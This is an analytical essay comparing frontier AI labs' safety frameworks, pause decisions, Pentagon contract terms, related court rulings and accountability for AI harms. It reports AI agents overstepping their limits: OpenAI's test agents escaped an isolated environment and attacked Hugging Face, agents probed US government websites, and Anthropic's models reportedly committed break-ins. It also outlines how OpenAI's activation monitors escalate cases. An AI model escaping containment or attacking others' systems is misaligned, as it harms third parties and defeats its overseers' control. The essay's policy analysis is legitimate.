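When a lab's researchers find a danger in a model, the lab's response depends largely on its safety framework, the published rules on what it tests for and how it will respond. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write their own. A strict rule doesn't constrain a lab until a model reaches the threshold the rule sets, so we need to know both what each lab promised and what it did when the promise became hard to keep.

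### If a model could help someone make a biological weapon

Six large American labs have a rule for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons:

| Lab and version | What triggers action | What follows | Who decides | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Anthropic keeps strong filters, access controls and security in place | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The board, after consulting the trust |
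| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model meaningfully helps novices make a known threat | No release until safeguards are good enough | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal group | The same people |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps people with modest resources enough to add severe harm | A written safety argument before wide release | A Google governance body | Google |
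| Meta, February 2025 | The model significantly helps someone carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios | No release, and no further development if the model alone would make the attack possible | Senior Meta managers | Meta |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Microsoft rates the risk high or critical | No release until safeguards lower the risk | Executive officers or their delegates | Microsoft, after review by its chief responsible AI officer |
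| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions | The model fails xAI's standard for release | Staff whom xAI assigns to each risk | xAI |

By June 2026, several labs, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the frameworks still sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker.

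If tests show that a new model can guide a biology student through growing a known pathogen, the model has reached the "High" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI can keep training the model but can't release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only if the model reaches the "Critical" level, for example because it could help an expert design a dangerous new pathogen.

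Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) would let the company release the same model with protections called ASL-3. These include classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous exchanges), checks on customers who need an exemption, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and measures against theft. In practice, OpenAI would probably use much the same safeguards.

xAI's rule is the most precise but also one of the weakest, because it measures how often a model refuses rather than what the model can do. A model that answers 4% of restricted questions passes, however expert its answers are. If each question has an independent 4% chance of getting through, someone who asks 20 of them has a 56% chance of at least one answer.

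Anthropic openly promises less than it thinks safety requires. It sets out its own commitments beside its recommendations for all labs, and the two differ most for new weapons that could be as deadly as COVID-19. It recommends that labs make their models safe even against well-funded teams that try to steal them or defeat their filters. For itself, it promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

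Three labs had to apply their rules on biological weapons in 2025. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in July, and Google reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level. Each company released its model with extra safeguards, so the two independent labs and the one inside a large company behaved similarly.

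### Who can say no, and who can rewrite the rule?

At all six labs, executives or their staff normally make the decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study by the nonprofit SaferAI, found that only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for risk. This officer also handles reports that the company has broken its own policy. If a report concerns the officer, staff can take it to a board member.

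The current policy also gives Anthropic's trust a limited veto that it didn't have in 2025. If Anthropic wants to release a model it has concluded is dangerous, and a major reason is that a rival already sells an equally dangerous one, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report behind the decision. This veto could matter a great deal in a close race. But it applies only if Anthropic acknowledges how much the rival's model influenced the decision, and the trust can't veto changes to the policy itself.

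OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, a power the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove, but the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can still halt a release. The institute's reviewers couldn't tell which body could stop a release at Google DeepMind without the agreement of top executives. On paper, both independent labs have a check outside management that Google DeepMind lacks.

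A check on individual releases is less useful if the company can rewrite the rule first. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. Some changes tightened it, such as one in April that let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports. But a change on May 14, 2025 removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological danger came from users getting past a public model's safeguards. That may be right, but outsiders are unlikely to find the standard very reassuring when the company relaxed it so soon before having to meet it.

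Anthropic (2026) also lists small breaches of its first policy. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other rounds. It then extended the time between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. Few labs have published such a list, so we can't tell whether Anthropic broke its rules more or less often than other labs.

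### Two outside ratings

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, measures them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them, and each area counts for a quarter of the total. Firm promises earned more points than phrases such as "we may consider". The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

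The study compares documents, so a lab can score well with promises it doesn't keep. It also rates Anthropic's policy as it stood before the company rewrote it in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index also covers conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed. The institute also campaigns for slower AI development, which may have influenced what it chose to measure.

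| | SaferAI's score for the framework | Index grade for the framework | Index score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not rated | Not rated |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study because it described specific attack scenarios, while Google relied more on wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google's overall score is well above Meta's in the index, partly because the index also counts research and openness about models. Anthropic and OpenAI are at the top of both ratings.

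### How much do the averages depend on one lab?

The index seems to show a large advantage for independent labs. Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI average 1.33. The gap of 1.14 points is roughly the difference between a C+ and a D+.

But xAI could go in either group. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, so it was an embedded lab when the institute stopped collecting evidence, but much of what earned it an F happened while it was independent. If we count it as independent, the independent average falls to 1.86 and the embedded average rises to 1.67, which shrinks the gap to 0.20.

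We can also leave out one lab at a time. In the table, a positive number means that the independent labs did better:

| Lab left out | Gap if xAI is embedded | Gap if xAI is independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.14 | +0.20 |
| Anthropic | +0.95 | −0.20 |
| OpenAI | +1.33 | −0.01 |
| Google DeepMind | +1.49 | +0.54 |
| Meta | +1.14 | −0.15 |
| xAI | +0.81 | +0.81 |

If xAI is counted as independent, leaving out any one of Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta puts the embedded labs ahead, though only slightly in OpenAI's case. Even if xAI stays in the embedded group, five labs are too few to show much. If ownership had no effect on safety, the two independent labs would still take the top two places one time in ten.

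The institute also graded four companies outside the United States. Mistral and Z.ai are independent, and Mistral came last. Alibaba Cloud is embedded. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so it could go in either group. With all four added and xAI kept as embedded, the gap is 0.47 if DeepSeek counts as embedded and 0.11 if it counts as independent.

SaferAI's scores give a more robust result. The independent labs lead by about 15 percentage points if we count xAI as embedded and by 8 if we count it as independent, and they stay ahead whichever lab we leave out. So on average, independent American labs wrote better frameworks in 2025. But xAI's framework scored lowest of the six, and xAI wrote it while it was independent. Anthropic and OpenAI probably did well for reasons that don't apply to every independent lab, such as founders who worried about AI early on and staff who still do.

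### Late and missing system cards

A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. A promise to publish one is easy to keep, since the lab should already have done the tests, but three labs failed to publish one on time in 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish the card when it made the model generally available, but many people were already using the model by then. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul.

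OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. This was fair, since OpenAI already had more capable models. The problem with this exception is that the company decides which models count as frontier models.

xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later, although its draft framework had promised to share test results. An adviser said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI hadn't released the findings. SaferAI's researchers note that the draft framework contained specific capability limits, and that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI removed those limits from the final version in August.

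In 2025, OpenAI and xAI were independent, while Google DeepMind was part of Google. Anthropic, also independent, usually publishes its model card on the day it releases a model, but OpenAI and xAI did not consistently publish theirs on time. Anthropic's record therefore doesn't show that independence makes a lab publish promptly.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to follow their own published frameworks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic has recently made in sales every eight minutes. Companies can limit which of their promises the law covers by writing a separate framework to comply with it. OpenAI (2026) did this in May and said that its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A company that broke one of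 those extra promises might not be breaking the law.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Safety frameworks once normally included a promise to pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that labs' policies share. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to pause that didn't depend on what other labs did. The company would pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford.

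Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. Besides the worry that careless labs would take the lead, it argues that a lab that stopped alone would lose its ability to do useful research on the most capable models. The current policy therefore contains promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
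| Every competitor at this level has strong safeguards | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. A model that helped people make biological weapons but could do neither of these things wouldn't trigger them. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can replace all its researchers, while one rival with poor safeguards is three months from doing the same. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not every competitor is careful, so its promises don't require it to delay. But it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

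Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company changed the promise openly, before it would have had to break it. If the company would have abandoned the promise under pressure, withdrawing it early is more honest. But worried employees and directors could have used the old promise to argue that the policy required a pause, and now they have to persuade executives that a pause is wise.

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas its earlier rule barred releasing anything above medium risk. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment and still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind described the protections in its 2025 framework as recommendations for the whole industry, because one lab's efforts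 would do little for society if the others didn't match them.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Two of these labs are independent and two are part of larger companies, so having a parent company can't explain the change. All four compete with one another, which seems a much more likely cause.

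### OpenAI pauses twice

The first lab to announce a pause for safety was OpenAI, the one under the most financial strain. The trouble began in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and over the next three months OpenAI stopped and restarted several kinds of work:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which its models could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one |
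| August 7 | Announced that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| September 1 | Rated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level |
| September 25 | Announced a second pause |
| October 1 | Resumed training |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. During the pause, the company closed off its research systems and extended its monitoring. A detector now checks a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff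 are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers.

The framework deserves some of the credit. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI also chose to restrict Astra before it was sure of the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases the final rating on the model's ability, with the right tools, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is the clearest case so far of a written threshold changing what a frontier lab did.

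But the framework hadn't prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI admitted that it needed a broader approach. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some other research runs unmonitored. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its own account it listed the attack first among the developments that led to them.

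The second pause followed reports that OpenAI's agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which would mean it began on September 20, five days before the public heard about it. Outsiders usually have to rely on the lab to say when a pause starts and what it covers.

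OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

These pauses are evidence that OpenAI has given something up for safety. It lost research time while it was short of money, and it said safety was the reason. They are also evidence against the idea that financial pressure determines how careful a lab is. No embedded lab is publicly known to have paused in a similar way, but a division of a large company can stop a training run without telling anyone, and its parent has little reason to announce it.

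Anthropic didn't pause in August either. It told Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. It also pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's explanation could be true, since a lab with better safeguards needs fewer pauses. But Anthropic later disclosed to investors that its own models had committed break-ins, which makes its confidence in August harder to accept.

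### Does every lab have to slow down together?

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has argued against slowing down alone because a lab that does so can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants the first of its proposed shared thresholds to test how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't said what a model would need to do to pass.

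The argument against a lab stopping alone is strongest for a long halt. If Anthropic stopped for two years, its rivals would overtake it, and its views on safety would probably count for less. The argument is much weaker for a pause of a few weeks. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and it was still one of the leading labs when they ended. No lab has promised to stop alone for up to a month whenever a model crosses a dangerous threshold, but a lab could do so and explain that it would need its rivals' cooperation to stop for longer.

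Promises that depend on competitors can also fail to slow anyone down. Suppose Anthropic will delay only if Google has strong safeguards, and Google will adopt them only if Anthropic does. Both could be willing to slow down and still carry on, because neither has promised to go first. SaferAI's researchers warn that labs that measure their risks against one another's can also gradually lower the standard together. If one lab cuts its testing from eight weeks to six, a second can cut its own to five and say that it has added little to the danger. The first can then cite the second's cut to justify shortening its tests again.

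A government could break the deadlock by setting the same limit for every lab. The frontier labs have signed a joint letter on pacing development, and Anthropic's policy says that outside bodies with authority over all developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. In September, President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". For now, an industry-wide slowdown would depend on voluntary promises, which four of the leading labs have weakened.

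## What did the labs do when the US military asked for fewer limits?

Frontier labs' records are hard to compare because the labs seldom face the same hard choice at the same time, but in 2026 the American military came close to giving them one. On January 9, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Under a plain version of this clause, the law is the only limit on what the military may do with a model.

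Anthropic refused. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted, though on different terms, and so did Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic did not object to military work in general. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for these customers to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

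These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to drop all its restrictions before Claude could join GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that existing surveillance law wasn't written for what AI makes possible.

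On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to "all lawful uses". If Amodei didn't agree, Hegseth said, he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused on February 26.

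### What the other labs signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* dates xAI's deal to March, and Google confirmed its deal on April 28. The labs have published only parts of these contracts, if anything:

| | General rule | Mass surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Who controls the safeguards |
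|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's existing terms | Most national security uses | Prohibited | Prohibited | Anthropic can't see or block any use |
| OpenAI, as amended March 2 | All lawful purposes | Prohibited if deliberate | Prohibited where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI runs its own filters |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | Google must adjust its filters if the government asks |
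| xAI | All lawful uses | Details not public | Details not public | Details not public |

OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had the same two limits as Anthropic, plus one against high-stakes automated decisions, and that it could enforce them better. The claim about enforcement has some merit, because OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, can update its filters and has security-cleared staff working alongside the military, whereas Anthropic relied on its customer's word.

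But OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker. If the Pentagon changed its policy to let a certain drone attack without human approval, the published clause would no longer forbid OpenAI's models from directing it. OpenAI says the contract locks in today's laws and policies, but the clause cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date only for the requirement to test such systems. The ban itself refers to Pentagon policy without a date. The company also argues that a model in the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon, but such a model could still choose targets for one.

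The labs' terms differ on surveillance. Suppose a military analyst buys phone-location records from a data broker and asks a model to identify everyone who attended a series of protests. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can lawfully buy such data and analyse it with AI. Anthropic's terms would forbid this. OpenAI's original terms were unclear, but the March 2 amendment explicitly covers purchased data. Google's contract only advises against it, and experts told Nolan that this advice is not enforceable.

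OpenAI made that amendment under pressure. So many users moved to Anthropic that Claude became the most popular app in Apple's store, according to The Decoder. Some of OpenAI's staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". OpenAI also told the government that it opposed labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic's refusal didn't keep AI out of the uses the company worried about, because a rival took its place within hours. This fits Fried and Reiter's argument that competitors pick up the business a principled company gives up. But the public dispute probably made the replacement contract stricter than it would otherwise have been.

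Google signed its Pentagon deal with less public attention and got weaker terms. It also can't see what the military asks its models on classified networks, which aren't connected to the internet, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Google defended the deal by saying that giving the military access to its ordinary commercial models on standard terms is a responsible way to support national security, as quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

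Google did turn down one military project, withdrawing in February from a $100 million contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones after it had advanced in the competition. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg show that it withdrew after an internal ethics review. The company seems willing to supply a general-purpose model but not to build a particular weapon. That distinction matters less on a network where the military can use the model to help plan attacks.

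### The government's response to Anthropic

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this covered Google and Amazon, which serve the Pentagon and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. The announcement could have shut down an independent lab by forcing its suppliers to drop it.

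The Pentagon's formal decision in early March was narrower. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. The government's later conduct didn't suggest it saw Anthropic as a saboteur. A day after signing off on the label, the Pentagon was still negotiating, and Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

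According to Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026), in *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*, the truce had ended by summer, and Anthropic and the administration were in another dispute, over access to Anthropic's Fable model. They settled it on June 30.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws and each had to go to a different court:

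| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, September 25 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
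| Effect | Strikes down one label and the wider bans | Leaves the other label in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, most of which it no longer defended. The government had warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. In court, it accepted that Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it, and that Claude is no riskier than any other AI system whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against a critic, though she added that it was free to buy its AI from someone else.

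The Washington judges were interpreting a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic may be unable to change an installed model, but it decides how each new version behaves, and the military will need new versions. The Pentagon also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to that use.

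The problem with the majority's reasoning is that almost any AI supplier could be a risk, because every lab decides how its next model behaves. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The technology industry shares some of this worry. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the trade association CCIA, calls the ruling troubling and says it leaves contractors uncertain.

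On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Anthropic has told investors that the dispute could harm its reputation whoever wins.

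### Google before and after Project Maven

Google's own staff had once made it give up military work. In 2017 it joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees protested the following year, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Eight years later, a similar protest failed:

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
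| The work | AI analysis of drone footage | Gemini on classified networks |
| Staff who signed a protest letter | About 4,000 | More than 580 before the deal, around 1,000 by early May |
| Competing suppliers | Palantir took over the work | OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms |
| Google's weapons pledge | Adopted after the protest | Withdrawn in February 2025 |
| Outcome | Google did not renew | Google signed |

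Google changed its position in stages. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract. It later withdrew its weapons pledge, citing global competition for leadership in AI. GenAI.mil launched in December 2025 with Gemini as its chatbot, and by March 2026 Google was supplying the Pentagon's three million staff with AI agents for unclassified work. The military was already a large customer when Google employees objected to classified work.

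In 2018, Google's workers demanded a rule, and the company published a pledge. Google later deliberately removed that pledge, so in 2026 workers had no published rule to hold the company to and had to persuade executives to accept the limit again.

### Why the second protest failed

Layoffs have made Google's employees more cautious, and some executives hope that AI can replace engineers, so a threat to resign worries executives less than it did. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had also made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A Google DeepMind researcher said that some staff didn't know about the Pentagon deal.

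The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, as well as senior DeepMind researchers, but about a third asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation. Alex Turner describes an equally frustrating private effort in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't sign, but it did so before anyone had answered his proposal.

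Workers at DeepMind then sought more lasting power by asking Google in May to recognise two British unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Fortune (2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted supported the bid, which aimed to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. That figure is weak evidence of opinion in the rest of the lab, because only union members could vote.

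Recognition might not have given them what they wanted anyway. Under British law, a union that wins recognition over an employer's objections can normally negotiate about pay, hours and holidays, but not about the employer's customers. A strike by the people who train Gemini would be a stronger threat, though Google's later shift of power from London to California may have weakened that threat too.

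Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* argues that AI workers are a rare check on governments that want AI for weapons and surveillance. The labs still compete for a small number of researchers, so this may be true of the most sought-after ones, but they will have less leverage if AI takes over more of their work. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They could do this as private citizens without their employers' permission, but the brief didn't change their employers' contracts.

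### Did independence make the difference?

The only lab that refused was independent, but this is weak evidence that independence matters, because OpenAI is also independent and signed almost immediately. If ownership had no effect and exactly one of the four labs was going to refuse, there would still be a 50% chance that it was independent.

DeepMind's history is better evidence. In 2014 its founders asked Google to keep their technology out of military use, but twelve years later the decision was Google's to make. An independent DeepMind might have signed anyway, as OpenAI did, but Hassabis would have had to make that choice himself and defend it to his staff.

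Leadership explains the split between Anthropic and OpenAI more convincingly. Amodei had written about AI-powered surveillance and autonomous weapons before the deadline, and he conducted the negotiations himself. His refusal is good evidence of his priorities, though we can't infer much from it about whether Anthropic's trust would have stopped him had he wanted to sign. But leadership can't easily explain why Google changed course, since Sundar Pichai was chief executive in both 2018 and 2026.

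Google's government business had grown since Maven. That contract was worth a few million dollars, so giving it up cost little. By 2026, a refusal could have endangered several larger contracts, though even a $9 billion contract shared with other companies is small compared with Alphabet's yearly profits.

The fear of retaliation probably mattered more. If Hegseth had announced the same ban on Google, he would have told every defence contractor to stop buying its advertising and cloud services. An embedded lab that defies the government can put its parent's whole business at risk, so the parent's executives have good reason to give in. But the Pentagon relied on Google and would have found it painful to cut off. Google had also seen the courts split over the measures against Anthropic before it signed. Lin temporarily blocked them in March, and the Washington court declined to do so in April.

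However, exposure to retaliation doesn't explain Anthropic's refusal, since the company was more exposed than any other lab. Hegseth had threatened it directly, and Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The labs also negotiated in different circumstances. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up limits it already had. OpenAI negotiated just as the military was losing a supplier, which may have helped it get some limits accepted. Google followed two months later, when the Pentagon had other labs to choose from and less need to make concessions. Timing, rather than how much each company cared about limits, may therefore explain some of the difference between OpenAI's and Google's terms.

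### Should a company set these limits at all?

If a democratic government has decided that a military operation is lawful, it seems wrong for an executive like Dario Amodei, whom voters didn't elect and can't remove, to forbid the tools it needs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's side. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming essential to military operations while keeping control over their lawful use.

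Michael said that in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. The Pentagon objected that an officer facing incoming missiles should not have to wait for a software company to answer the phone. Anthropic seems to have been offering flexibility, but the Pentagon understandably took this as a demand for a veto.

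Anthropic doesn't dispute that the government makes military decisions. Its defenders reply that refusing to sell something isn't the same as giving orders. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers would accept his terms, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch to one. A manufacturer may also know better than its customer when a product isn't ready. If an aircraft maker said that its plane would break up in a steep dive, few people would accuse it of taking over military decisions.

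A use of AI can also be lawful without voters having approved it. Congress wrote most surveillance law before AI could combine millions of scattered records into a profile of each person, so a practice can be legal only because nobody had thought to ban it. When the military uses AI on classified networks, the public can't see how officials interpret the law. Congress could decide openly whether the military may use AI for these purposes, which would be more democratic than leaving the decision to Hegseth or Amodei.

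The reply is weaker if the military can't buy elsewhere. If only one lab had a good enough model, or every lab adopted the same limits, refusing to sell would amount to making national policy. The reply also doesn't fully answer Thayer's worry about control. Anthropic can't switch off a model that the military has already installed, but a military that depends on Claude will eventually need the next version, and Anthropic will decide how that version behaves.

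## Who answers when a lab's AI causes harm?

In the summer of 2026, several labs had to answer for harm because models they were still testing broke into other organisations' computers. No customer had asked for this, unlike in the Pentagon's request for fewer limits, when each lab had to decide what it would let a customer do.

People who ask who is responsible for such an accident may want to know any of four things: who made the decision behind it, who has to explain it, who pays, and whom outsiders can force to change course. The answers could be an engineer, a spokesperson, an insurer and a chief executive. They also depend partly on whether the lab has a parent:

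| | OpenAI, an independent lab | Google DeepMind, an embedded lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's executives, though the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | The head of the lab, under the parent's chief executive |
| Who explains | OpenAI's executives and the Foundation's directors | Mostly the parent's executives, lawyers and spokespeople |
| Who pays | OpenAI and, through the value of their shares, its owners | The parent, from the profits of all its businesses |
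| Who can force a change | Courts, regulators, the Foundation, and the attorneys general who supervise it | Courts, regulators, the parent's chief executive and board, and its controlling founders |

### Who decided to run the test?

In July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Nobody directed the individual steps, so it might seem that nobody made a decision they should have to answer for.

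Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, disagrees. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which his office filed on November 16, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in a flawed environment that it didn't monitor properly. No court has ruled on these claims, but Bonta sensibly focuses on OpenAI's decisions, because someone there chose the environment and the safeguards, regardless of what the agents did next.

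The harm also came before any release, during an internal test. The strongest checks on OpenAI are the Foundation's committee and the company's safety framework, which both apply mostly to releases. It isn't clear that either covered the test, so the people with the most power to block it may never have been asked to approve it.

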